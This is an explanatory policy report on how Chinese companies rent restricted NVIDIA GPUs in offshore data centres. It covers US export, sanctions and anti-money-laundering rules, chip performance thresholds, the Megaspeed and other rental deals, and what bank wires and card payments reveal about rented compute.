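# Payment trails of rented AI compute: offshore clouds, crypto-paid GPU marketplaces and the reach of financial monitoring

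## What is rented, what is restricted, and what a payment record is

Compute rental, also known as remote access, means paying to run work on someone else's chips over a network, without receiving the chips. The business is large and mostly routine, but it became a security policy issue because the United States restricts the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China, while Chinese companies have rented the same chips in data centres in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

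Customs officers can inspect chips shipped across a border, but a rental crosses it only as data. Outside the data centre, the most regular trace of a rental is the payment. Banks and other payment firms already check their customers and transfers for signs of crime. Whether the same checks could show who is renting restricted chips depends first on how providers sell compute and on what the law restricts.

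### How providers sell compute

These chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which developers use to train and run most AI models. Large models need many of them working together. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the chips US controls mainly target, sells a server called the DGX B200 in which eight GPUs exchange data at a combined 14.4 terabytes per second. A cluster connects many such servers over a fast network so that a single job can run across all of them. NVIDIA bases its projection of training speed on 4,096 eight-GPU servers, or 32,768 GPUs.

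Renters pay for the network as well as the GPUs. It is much harder to train one large model on a thousand GPUs in separate buildings, connected only by ordinary internet links, than on a thousand GPUs in one cluster.

At the small end of the market, providers rent out GPUs on demand, often by the hour. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a rental company's guide to one widely used GPU, lists the chip with per-minute billing and no contract. The renter opens an account and pays for the time the machine runs. Renters who need capacity for longer reserve a number of GPUs for a fixed term, usually in return for a lower price and guaranteed availability. In the Southeast Asian data centres that Tan describes, Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years.

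A very large customer may rent a dedicated cluster, which the provider reserves or even builds for that customer alone. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent obtained access to 15,000 NVIDIA B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

Resellers complicate all of these arrangements. A reseller buys compute from a provider and sells it on, so the provider's books show the reseller as the customer, and only the reseller's books show the renter. Another company may own the building and lease space, power and cooling to the firms that own the servers, which is called co-location. The rent it collects reveals little about who uses the machines.

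### Three bodies of law, one rental

Suppose that a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in Shanghai rents 500 GPUs from a data centre in Malaysia and pays each month by bank transfer in dollars. Officials and compliance staff could examine this rental under three separate bodies of US law, and would look for different things under each.

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, looks at whether a controlled item is going to a destination, user or use that requires a licence. In the example, a BIS officer would traditionally have examined the shipment of chips to Malaysia. The monthly rent payments came later and involved no shipment of goods.

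Sanctions apply to persons and, in some programmes, to whole countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions lists. It looks at whether any party to the deal is listed, is owned by someone who is, or is in an embargoed country. Sanctions can cover services as well as goods, so it makes little difference to OFAC that the chips stayed in Malaysia. But if neither the Singapore company nor its parent is under sanctions, OFAC has no ground to object, however powerful the chips are.

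Anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to establish who its customer is, a duty known as KYC (know your customer), and to watch for transfers that do not fit what it knows. The bank files a confidential report on any transfer it finds suspicious with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects such reports. Its compliance officer looks for hidden owners, criminal proceeds and payments with no evident business purpose. A software company that pays its computing bill every month out of ordinary earnings shows none of these.

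The rental in the example could therefore satisfy the bank and OFAC and still be the sort of access that export-control officials want to prevent. Conversely, a provider that rents a single weak GPU to a person under sanctions may breach sanctions law, even though the chip would not concern export-control officials.

The BIS Entity List is an export control that looks much like a sanctions list. It names foreign parties that can receive US items only under a licence. Being listed does not by itself freeze a company's money or forbid banks to handle its payments.

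### Why renting was not an export

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules. It set out this position in an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009, replying to a company that had asked in October 2008 how the rules applied to grid and cloud computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). BIS reasoned that the provider of computing capacity is not exporting because it is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals, that transfer would count as an export.

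Other answers in the opinion widened the gap. BIS said that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took home. A user abroad could not be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so in that situation there was normally no exporter. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines remotely, but BIS decided that the bar did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

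Under the opinion, a US provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that it would. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what applications its customers ran, and a provider in that position will seldom know whether it is assisting such work. BIS also reminded the company that it might need an OFAC licence to serve certain destinations or persons. In its review *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), the law firm Nixon Peabody observed that the early opinions left the burden of compliance on the user of the cloud, not the provider.

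The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) confirmed this reasoning on a narrower question, where a foreign customer used software on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government and the software contained encryption that would otherwise have needed a licence. It allowed that some technology might be exported in the process. The lawyer DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services.

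Neither opinion concerned AI chips. But the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, as a result, a data centre could give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence. Tan points out that this access was lawful whether the data centre was abroad or in the United States. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to the export licences for chips going to foreign data centres, but it generally had not. It had less scope to restrict remote use at domestic data centres, because selling chips to a company operating inside the United States is not an export.

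That partly changed in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply large volumes of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. China here includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

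### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS measures the power of a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the figure in teraFLOPS or TOPS (trillions of operations per second) on the manufacturer's datasheet, so the calculation is that figure multiplied by the bit length.

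If a chip works at several bit lengths, the notes require using the highest TPP. They also require the figure for dense matrices. Recent GPUs have a faster mode that skips multiplications by zero in sparse matrices, and manufacturers often advertise its speed.

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit operations, but according to a footnote in the datasheet, this is the sparse figure and the dense one is half as large. The dense speed is therefore 1,979 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using the advertised speed would double the result. For the newer B200, Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaFLOPS (4,500 teraFLOPS) dense and 9 petaFLOPS sparse. The dense speed gives a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

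| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | no figure listed |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 |

The result is the same in every column because these chips double their speed each time the numbers halve in length. NVIDIA's specifications for the eight-GPU server also give 9 petaFLOPS per chip at 4 bits (72 petaFLOPS divided by eight). At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations use, the H100 reaches only 67 teraFLOPS, for a product of 4,288, but the higher value is the one that counts.

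Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to put a chip in the strictest category of control. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the B200's is seven and a half times. The think tank IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the rule's second limit of 1,600 for chips that also have high performance for their area. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case licensing to buyers in China for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both limits and the B200 is over both, so which one a customer is using can matter a good deal.

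The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, as do about 440 B200s. TPP measures speed, so it does not depend on how long the chips are rented.

### Four facts, and what a payment can carry

A payment record is the information about a transfer kept by the firms that move the money. For a bank transfer, it typically includes the two accounts, the names of their holders, the amount, the date and sometimes a line of reference text. The thresholds above which the law requires particular details vary with the type of payment. A cryptocurrency transfer leaves a public entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that shows account addresses instead of names. The payer's bank does not normally see the compute provider's own records, which include invoices listing machines and hours and technical logs showing when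 each machine ran.

Policing rented compute would require knowing who really uses it, how much, on which chips and for what purpose.

A bank payment is most informative about the user, because the bank has had to identify the account holder. But the account holder is the payer, who may not be the user. When a subsidiary or reseller pays, the transfer may not name the user at all, and Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can also hide a renter's real owner. To trace the user from the payer, an investigator needs ownership records or the reseller's customer list.

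The quantity of compute is harder to recover, because the sum paid is the hourly price per GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs and the number of hours. At the same hourly price, 1,000 GPUs for one hour cost as much as one GPU for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), but the 1,000 GPUs have a thousand times the aggregate TPP. An analyst who knows the price and the length of the contract can estimate the number of chips. The estimate may be quite good for a long reserved contract with equal monthly instalments, but it will be rough for an on-demand account that also pays for storage and other services.

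A payment record shows even less about the type of chip. The same monthly bill might cover more H100s or fewer B200s. The payer could name the chip model in a transfer's reference line, but that line usually holds an invoice number. The invoice lists the chips if the provider itemises them.

The amount of a payment does not show what the compute is used for. Customers rent compute for video games and financial simulations as well as for training AI models, and Tan notes that policymakers may want to leave ordinary commercial uses such as streaming and storage alone. The provider is better placed than any bank to tell these uses apart, since it runs the machines. Cloud companies have the technical means to monitor their customers' workloads, but they generally say that they do not, partly to protect privacy.

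## How Chinese firms rent restricted GPUs abroad, and who pays whom

In a large offshore rental, the Chinese renter uses chips shipped from the United States to a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The renter pays a cloud operator, which owns the servers and sells time on them. The operator pays a landlord for space and electricity and a server builder for the machines, and the builder buys the GPUs from NVIDIA. In some rentals, the renter pays the operator through another company, either a reseller or a subsidiary that the renter has set up in Singapore.

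The operator has to buy the servers before it can rent them out, but the renter usually pays in instalments over several years. A lender, the operator's shareholders, or the renter (through a deposit) has to cover the gap. Outsiders often know least about this financing, although they could learn a lot from it about who is behind a cluster.

### INF Tech and an Indonesian telecoms company

The simplest documented chain ends with INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech was using about 2,300 GPUs in Jakarta from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* retraces the sales. NVIDIA sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server builder, which sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company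 Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Indosat paid roughly $43,000 for each of the 2,304 GPUs. It bought the racks after securing INF Tech as a customer.

The hardware payment from Indonesia to California would have looked to a bank like a telecoms company buying servers. Only the rent INF Tech owed Indosat connected the cluster to a Chinese company.

The machines stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer describes the chips as having made their way to China. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal because of the machines' location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. At the B200's TPP of 36,000 per chip, the 2,300 chips total about 83 million, roughly seven times the 12 million threshold in the licence rule of November 2026.

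Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres is the supplier in the two largest chains described below.

### ByteDance and a Malaysian operator with little hardware

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned a cluster more than fifteen times the size of INF Tech's. On 12 March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200 chips in total. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use it for research and development outside China and to serve AI customers worldwide.

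Aolani would own and operate the cluster and Aivres would supply it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. But Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so it needed about 25 times that sum, and it was not clear who would provide it. If a bank lent the money against a long contract with ByteDance, the bank presumably read the contract and knew who the user was. If ByteDance paid in advance, the Malaysian company would own machines that a Chinese company had financed.

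This difference had little legal effect because US law at the time generally did not restrict remote use, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. NVIDIA said that ByteDance could lawfully use the cluster as long as its construction complied with export controls. The rules were stricter for shipping the same chips to ByteDance in China. Even the Trump administration's recent relaxations excluded Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

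The published account of the deal relies on people familiar with it and describes a plan, so it does not establish that all 36,000 chips are running. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. In Tan's judgement, ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have already trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

### Tencent and a Japanese operator that would not name it

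The Japanese provider in the Tencent deal is Datasection. It announces its large contracts, so outsiders know more about its prices than about Indosat's or Aolani's. Its purchases suggest that the 15,000 GPUs are a mix of B200s and newer B300s, though Tan describes them all as B200s. Datasection bought 625 servers with 5,000 B200s from the builder Giga Computing, and its Sydney cluster has 10,000 B300s in 1,250 servers, as DIGITIMES reported.

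The B200s were for a site in Osaka. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for them, supported by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, according to an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That leaves $134 million for everything else, including electricity, the building, interest and profit.

These figures also imply a price of just over $3 per GPU-hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so 5,000 GPUs supply about 131 million GPU-hours, and $406 million comes to about $3.09 per GPU-hour. The total of $1.2 billion for 15,000 GPUs over three years gives about $3.04. Both results assume that the contracts cover all the chips around the clock. The two prices are close enough to suggest that an analyst who knew the going rate could have estimated the size of the cluster from the value of the contract.

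Datasection announced only that the chips were for "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers", and its chief executive, citing confidentiality, would not confirm that this was Tencent. A person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan identified Tencent as the customer, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which relays a report by Barron's.

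Tencent also deals with Datasection through a third party, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*. If that third party pays the bills, Datasection's bank may see the third party's name instead of Tencent's. Like ByteDance's arrangement, the rental was lawful at the time.

### Google, Microsoft and the public tenders

Chinese companies can also rent from the largest American clouds. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft have both offered them NVIDIA chips in data centres outside China, as have many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia. A single company can own the building, buy the servers and bill the renter, which makes the chain much shorter and leaves fewer outside payments to examine. The customer simply pays a cloud bill, and no small operator makes an unexplained $2.5 billion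 purchase. The report shows that the service was on offer but doesn't give a total for how much compute Chinese firms rented this way.

The count of at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities comes from a different kind of evidence, tender documents, in which public institutions describe what they want to buy and invite suppliers to bid. A tender for access to a restricted chip or a foreign cloud service shows both who the prospective user is and what it wants, which a payment record seldom does. The eleven entities sought access, but the count does not show how many obtained it or how much compute they used.

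C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has applied the same method to purchases of the chips themselves. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The buyers often included the GPUs in large orders for many products. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products handled many of the transactions.

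Some documents list both the GPUs and their intended use. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, an older GPU that the US has restricted since October 2022, for what it called a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS marks this as a tender that had not yet led to a contract.

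The fuller report by C4ADS (2026), published in September, adds trade and corporate records. In the trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents name. The shipments and university purchases it counted total about $15 million, less than a sixth of what Indosat paid for INF Tech's cluster.

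These figures cover chips going to China, which US rules restricted, but not rentals abroad, which the rules allowed. A private company that rents GPUs in Malaysia does not have to publish a tender, and customs does not record its use of them. Trade data can still show the servers arriving there. Using corporate records, C4ADS focused on a company that had imported a very large number of them.

### Megaspeed: the best-documented chain

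Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company whose main operations are in Malaysia. C4ADS reports that the company imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, and cites press reports that it was NVIDIA's largest importer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and is wholly owned by another Singapore company, Swiftdata, according to company filings that Reuters examined for AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The filings show that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Yet it spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, so its own cash clearly had not paid for that growth. According to Thairath, Bloomberg had also found that Megaspeed imported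 equipment worth thousands of times its cash in hand without explaining where the money came from.

On 1 December 2026, Reuters published details of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total about $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that this figure includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not turnover. The most prominent customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed the largest hardware orders.

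| Payer | Payee | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex (Singapore) | Megaspeed | Refundable deposit, 615 systems | $2.12 billion |
| Apex (Singapore) | Megaspeed | Refundable deposit, 440 systems | $1.52 billion |
| Speedmatrix (Malaysia) | Aivres (California) | 249 GB300 systems | $804 million |
| Speedmatrix (Malaysia) | Aivres (California) | 3,450 H100 servers, in two orders | $843 million |
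| Speedmatrix (Malaysia) | Aivres (California) | 3,066 H200 servers, in two orders | $746 million |
| Megaspeed group | YTL DC South (Malaysia) | 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity for seven years | $897 million |

The deposits are unusually large for a rental, at about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix was to pay Aivres about $3.23 million for each GB300 system, before extra components, and Indosat had paid about $3.1 million for each of its racks. If the deposits were for racks of the same kind, Apex was paying roughly the full price of the hardware up front. Megaspeed would then have needed little money of its own, which would explain how a company with so little cash could order so much. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) cites earlier Reuters reporting that Apex paid Megaspeed and other suppliers some $4.2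 billion in advance for Southeast Asian compute.

Some customer agreements also match hardware orders in size. The Alibaba transactions include a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems from Aivres, which would make the agreement exactly 180 petaflops per system, about what one rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs can do at 16 bits. Another agreement, for $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, and one of the H200 orders was for the same number of servers. Both matches are consistent with Megaspeed buying those machines to order for Alibaba, but neither proves it.

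Capacity stated in petaflops is close to TPP, the quantity that BIS measures. If the agreement's 44,820 petaflops refer to 16-bit operations, they amount to a TPP of about 717 million, roughly sixty times the 12 million threshold. Anyone with the contract could have calculated this, but someone who saw only the transfer would have known only that the sum was large.

A bank handling the deposits would also have seen one Singapore company paying another, although Apex's parent was Chinese and the machines were in other countries. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies had about $300 million of cloud-services agreements with each other, so some of the transfers between them were rent and others may have been funding. The agreement with the landlord, YTL DC South, required a $300 million bank guarantee. A bank giving such a guarantee has to judge whether the tenant can pay, so it has good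 reason to ask about the tenant's customers.

Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who ultimately used the equipment, or whether Megaspeed obtained any US export licences it needed. The records do not show chips reaching China. Renting capacity to Alibaba was not in itself illegal in 2024 and 2025. But US rules introduced in 2023 aimed to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. A rental becomes harder to distinguish from such a purchase as the customer's deposit approaches the full price of the hardware.

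### What US officials suspect, and what the companies answer

US officials suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which would be more serious than renting them to Chinese customers. They opened an investigation in 2024. Late that year, BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site and reportedly found NVIDIA servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Unused servers are easy to ship onwards, but a company that buys servers faster than it can install them would also have some. Other observers described a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian shopfront without engineers.

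According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no-sell" list in June. Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300 systems, placed with Aivres rather than NVIDIA, is dated July 2025. Whether Aivres delivered is unknown, but the dates suggest that a customer can still order chips through a server builder after the chip maker refuses to sell to it. NVIDIA has since said that it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

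In October 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, which he described as a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating possible breaches of domestic law. According to *What is Megaspeed* (Ng, 2026), Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the investigation concerns suspected false declarations linked to server purchases.

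On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. The listing covers every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse licence applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS does not claim in the rule that a diversion took place.

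Five days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. This is more direct evidence of restricted chips inside China than anything in the contract records. But the link to Alice Huang does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied the chips, and the company says she left in August 2025.

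Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). If the firm publishes the count and compares it with the import records, that could largely settle whether any GPUs were diverted, but it would not show who had used them. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

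Culper Research, a short seller that profits if NVIDIA's shares fall, goes further than the US government. It alleges that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed, and that Chinese demand, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries, produced more than 20% of NVIDIA's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year (Benzinga, *Tip of the Iceberg*). The deposits in the internal records support the idea that Alibaba's money paid for much of the hardware, but not the 20% figure, which depends on many other companies.

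### Whether payments gave any of the deals away

No public account of these deals says that a bank or a payment record first exposed them. People familiar with the plans told the Wall Street Journal about ByteDance and Aolani, and Tencent's name came from a business contact. The state-linked buyers had published their own tenders. In Megaspeed's case, US authorities have said only that they noticed suspicious activity in 2024, which they could have learned of from a shipping record, a bank's report or another source. Banks' reports to FinCEN are confidential, so a bank may have alerted the authorities without the public knowing.

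Financial records were more useful once investigators were looking at a particular company. Megaspeed's accounts showed the gap between its cash and its imports. In November 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) traced the connection with Alibaba through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The internal records then provided amounts and numbers of machines. But these sources were company accounts and contract approvals, which contain much more information than the resulting bank transfers.

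Megaspeed's banks could have noticed some of this earlier. The company had no revenue in 2023 and $3 billion of assets a year later, and a careful compliance officer would have asked why. Megaspeed could legitimately have answered, at least for the Alibaba money, that a large and solvent customer was paying in advance for a service it could lawfully rent. Under the rules of the time, that answer might well have satisfied the banks.

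### Demand at the end of 2026

Chinese demand for offshore compute was still large when the rules changed in November 2026. Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed runs until March 2028. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market, where Chinese customers hold long reservations, to exceed $30 billion by 2030. Datasection, whose first 15,000 GPUs went mostly to Tencent, was adding 5,000-GPU clusters near Tokyo and in Bangkok. For the year to March 2027, it forecast revenue of 15.9 billion yen from each cluster and 34.2 billion yen from its first project in Australia, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. The forecast predates the licence rule, and the figures again omit customers' names, so it is hard to judge how much of the revenue depends on Chinese firms.

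Data-centre owners have been the first to react since November. DayOne, which had leased 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to the Megaspeed unit Speedmatrix, told its lenders in late November that it was ending the contracts, according to the Bloomberg story in ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A data-centre business owned by Bain Capital has also removed Megaspeed as a tenant, and other owners are looking more closely at tenants that give Chinese customers remote access. Such tenants can lose their data-centre space even while their customers are still willing to pay.

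## What banks and card networks record when compute is paid for

Suppose the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent needs 30,000 GPU-hours in one month, enough to run about 41 GPUs continuously. At roughly $3 per GPU-hour, the price Datasection's contracts imply, this costs $90,000. The company could pay a Malaysian cloud operator with a single bank wire. It could also open an account with a large cloud company, which would charge a corporate card each time the unpaid bill reached a set amount. If that amount were $2,500, the card would be charged 36 times.

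### One wire of $90,000

The Singapore company instructs its bank to pay the operator's account in Malaysia. The bank debits the company and sends a payment message. If the payment is in dollars, it usually also passes through at least one American bank, because foreign banks keep dollar accounts there. This correspondent bank debits the Singapore bank's account, credits the Malaysian bank or its correspondent, and forwards the message. The Malaysian bank then credits the operator. A dollar payment between two Asian companies can therefore come under US anti-money-laundering rules, but only at the American bank that handles it.

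The message has fields for the payer's and payee's names and account numbers, the payer's address, the banks, the amount, the currency and the date. A free-text field of up to 140 characters can hold an invoice number or a short description. The current international format also has an optional field for the "ultimate debtor", the party on whose behalf the payer is paying. If the Singapore company entered its parent's name there, every bank in the chain would see it, but a subsidiary that rents compute in its own name has little reason to name its parent.

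US rules cover much the same details. *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information on Funds Transfers* (Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN, 2020) describes the recordkeeping rule for transfers of $3,000 or more. The sender's bank must keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank. It must also keep the recipient's name, address and account number if the sender supplies them. The travel rule requires the sender's bank to send these details with the payment, and any intermediary bank to forward the details it receives. In the example, the American correspondent must also keep a copy of the payment order. Neither rule requires anyone to record what the payer bought.

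The Singapore bank's know-your-customer files probably name the Shanghai parent, which the bank leaves out of the payment message. The American bank's customer is the Singapore bank, so the American bank would have to ask the Singapore bank for that information. The Malaysian bank sees every wire into the operator's account, from all of the operator's renters, so an investigator reconstructing the operator's customer list from payments would probably start there.

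### The same sum in 36 card charges

In a card payment, the cloud company submits each charge to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the Singapore company its card. The issuer approves or declines the charge within seconds, and the banks settle later in bulk.

Each charge carries the card number (or a token that stands in for it), the amount, the currency, the time, and the merchant's name, location and identification number. It also carries a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. These codes are broad. A cloud company and a small web-design studio might both have the code for computer programming and data processing.

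The issuer knows who holds the card and can see 36 charges from the same merchant. The acquirer knows the cloud company but sees most of its customers only as card numbers. The network sees the card and the merchant in every charge but generally doesn't know who the cardholder is.

A corporate card payment can carry more detail than a wire. Some merchants attach invoice lines with a description, quantity and unit price for each item, usually because the network then charges them less. A cloud company could use such a line to report 833 hours of H100 time, but it has no duty to do so.

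| Information | In the wire | In the card charges | In the provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Name, address and account number | Card number; the issuer knows the name | Account holder and billing contact |
| Purpose | Short free text, often an invoice number | Merchant's category code, sometimes invoice lines | Itemised bill |
| Chip type and hours | Missing unless the payer types them in | Missing unless the merchant adds invoice lines | Yes |
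| Workload | Missing | Missing | Only if the provider monitors it |
| Real user | Missing if a subsidiary or reseller pays | Missing if a subsidiary or reseller pays | Missing if the account belongs to a reseller |

### What the dollar thresholds cover

Several US rules depend on the size of a payment, but they apply to different kinds of payment, and some matter much more for compute than others.

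| Amount | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or more | Bank wires and transfers through money transmitters | Keep the details and pass them on |
| More than $10,000 | Cash that a customer pays in or takes out in one business day | Report to FinCEN |
| $5,000 or more, singly or in total | Transactions that a bank finds suspicious | File a suspicious activity report |
| $2,000 or more, singly or in total | Transactions that a money transmitter finds suspicious | File a suspicious activity report |

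Money transmitters are firms that send money for customers without being banks. The $10,000 report covers banknotes and coins, so neither the wire nor the card charges would trigger it. FinCEN can lower that threshold for a particular area. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN's current order for parts of the southwest border covers cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 and runs until March 2027.

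Financial institutions generally have to file suspicious activity reports only for transactions of at least $5,000, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice Emphasizing That Financial Institutions Should Monitor* (2023). They may report smaller payments voluntarily. An institution must report a payment above the floor only if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is designed to evade anti-money-laundering rules, that it has no apparent lawful purpose, or that it facilitates a crime such as export-control evasion (FinCEN and BIS, joint notice of November 2023). Until November 2026, an ordinary offshore rental would normally have met none of these grounds, whatever its price.

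Card payments fall outside the travel rule because the rule covers transfers that begin with the payer's order to a bank or transmitter, and a card charge begins with a request from the merchant. The regulation's definitions also exclude transfers through point-of-sale systems, cash machines and the automated clearing house, the US network that processes direct debits and many business payments in batches. A new consumer-protection law had brought most remittances abroad under a statute whose transfers the travel rule excluded. The Federal Register's *Definitions of Transmittal of Funds and Funds Transfer* (2013) amended the definitions to keep those remittances inside the rule, but did not extend the rule to cards.

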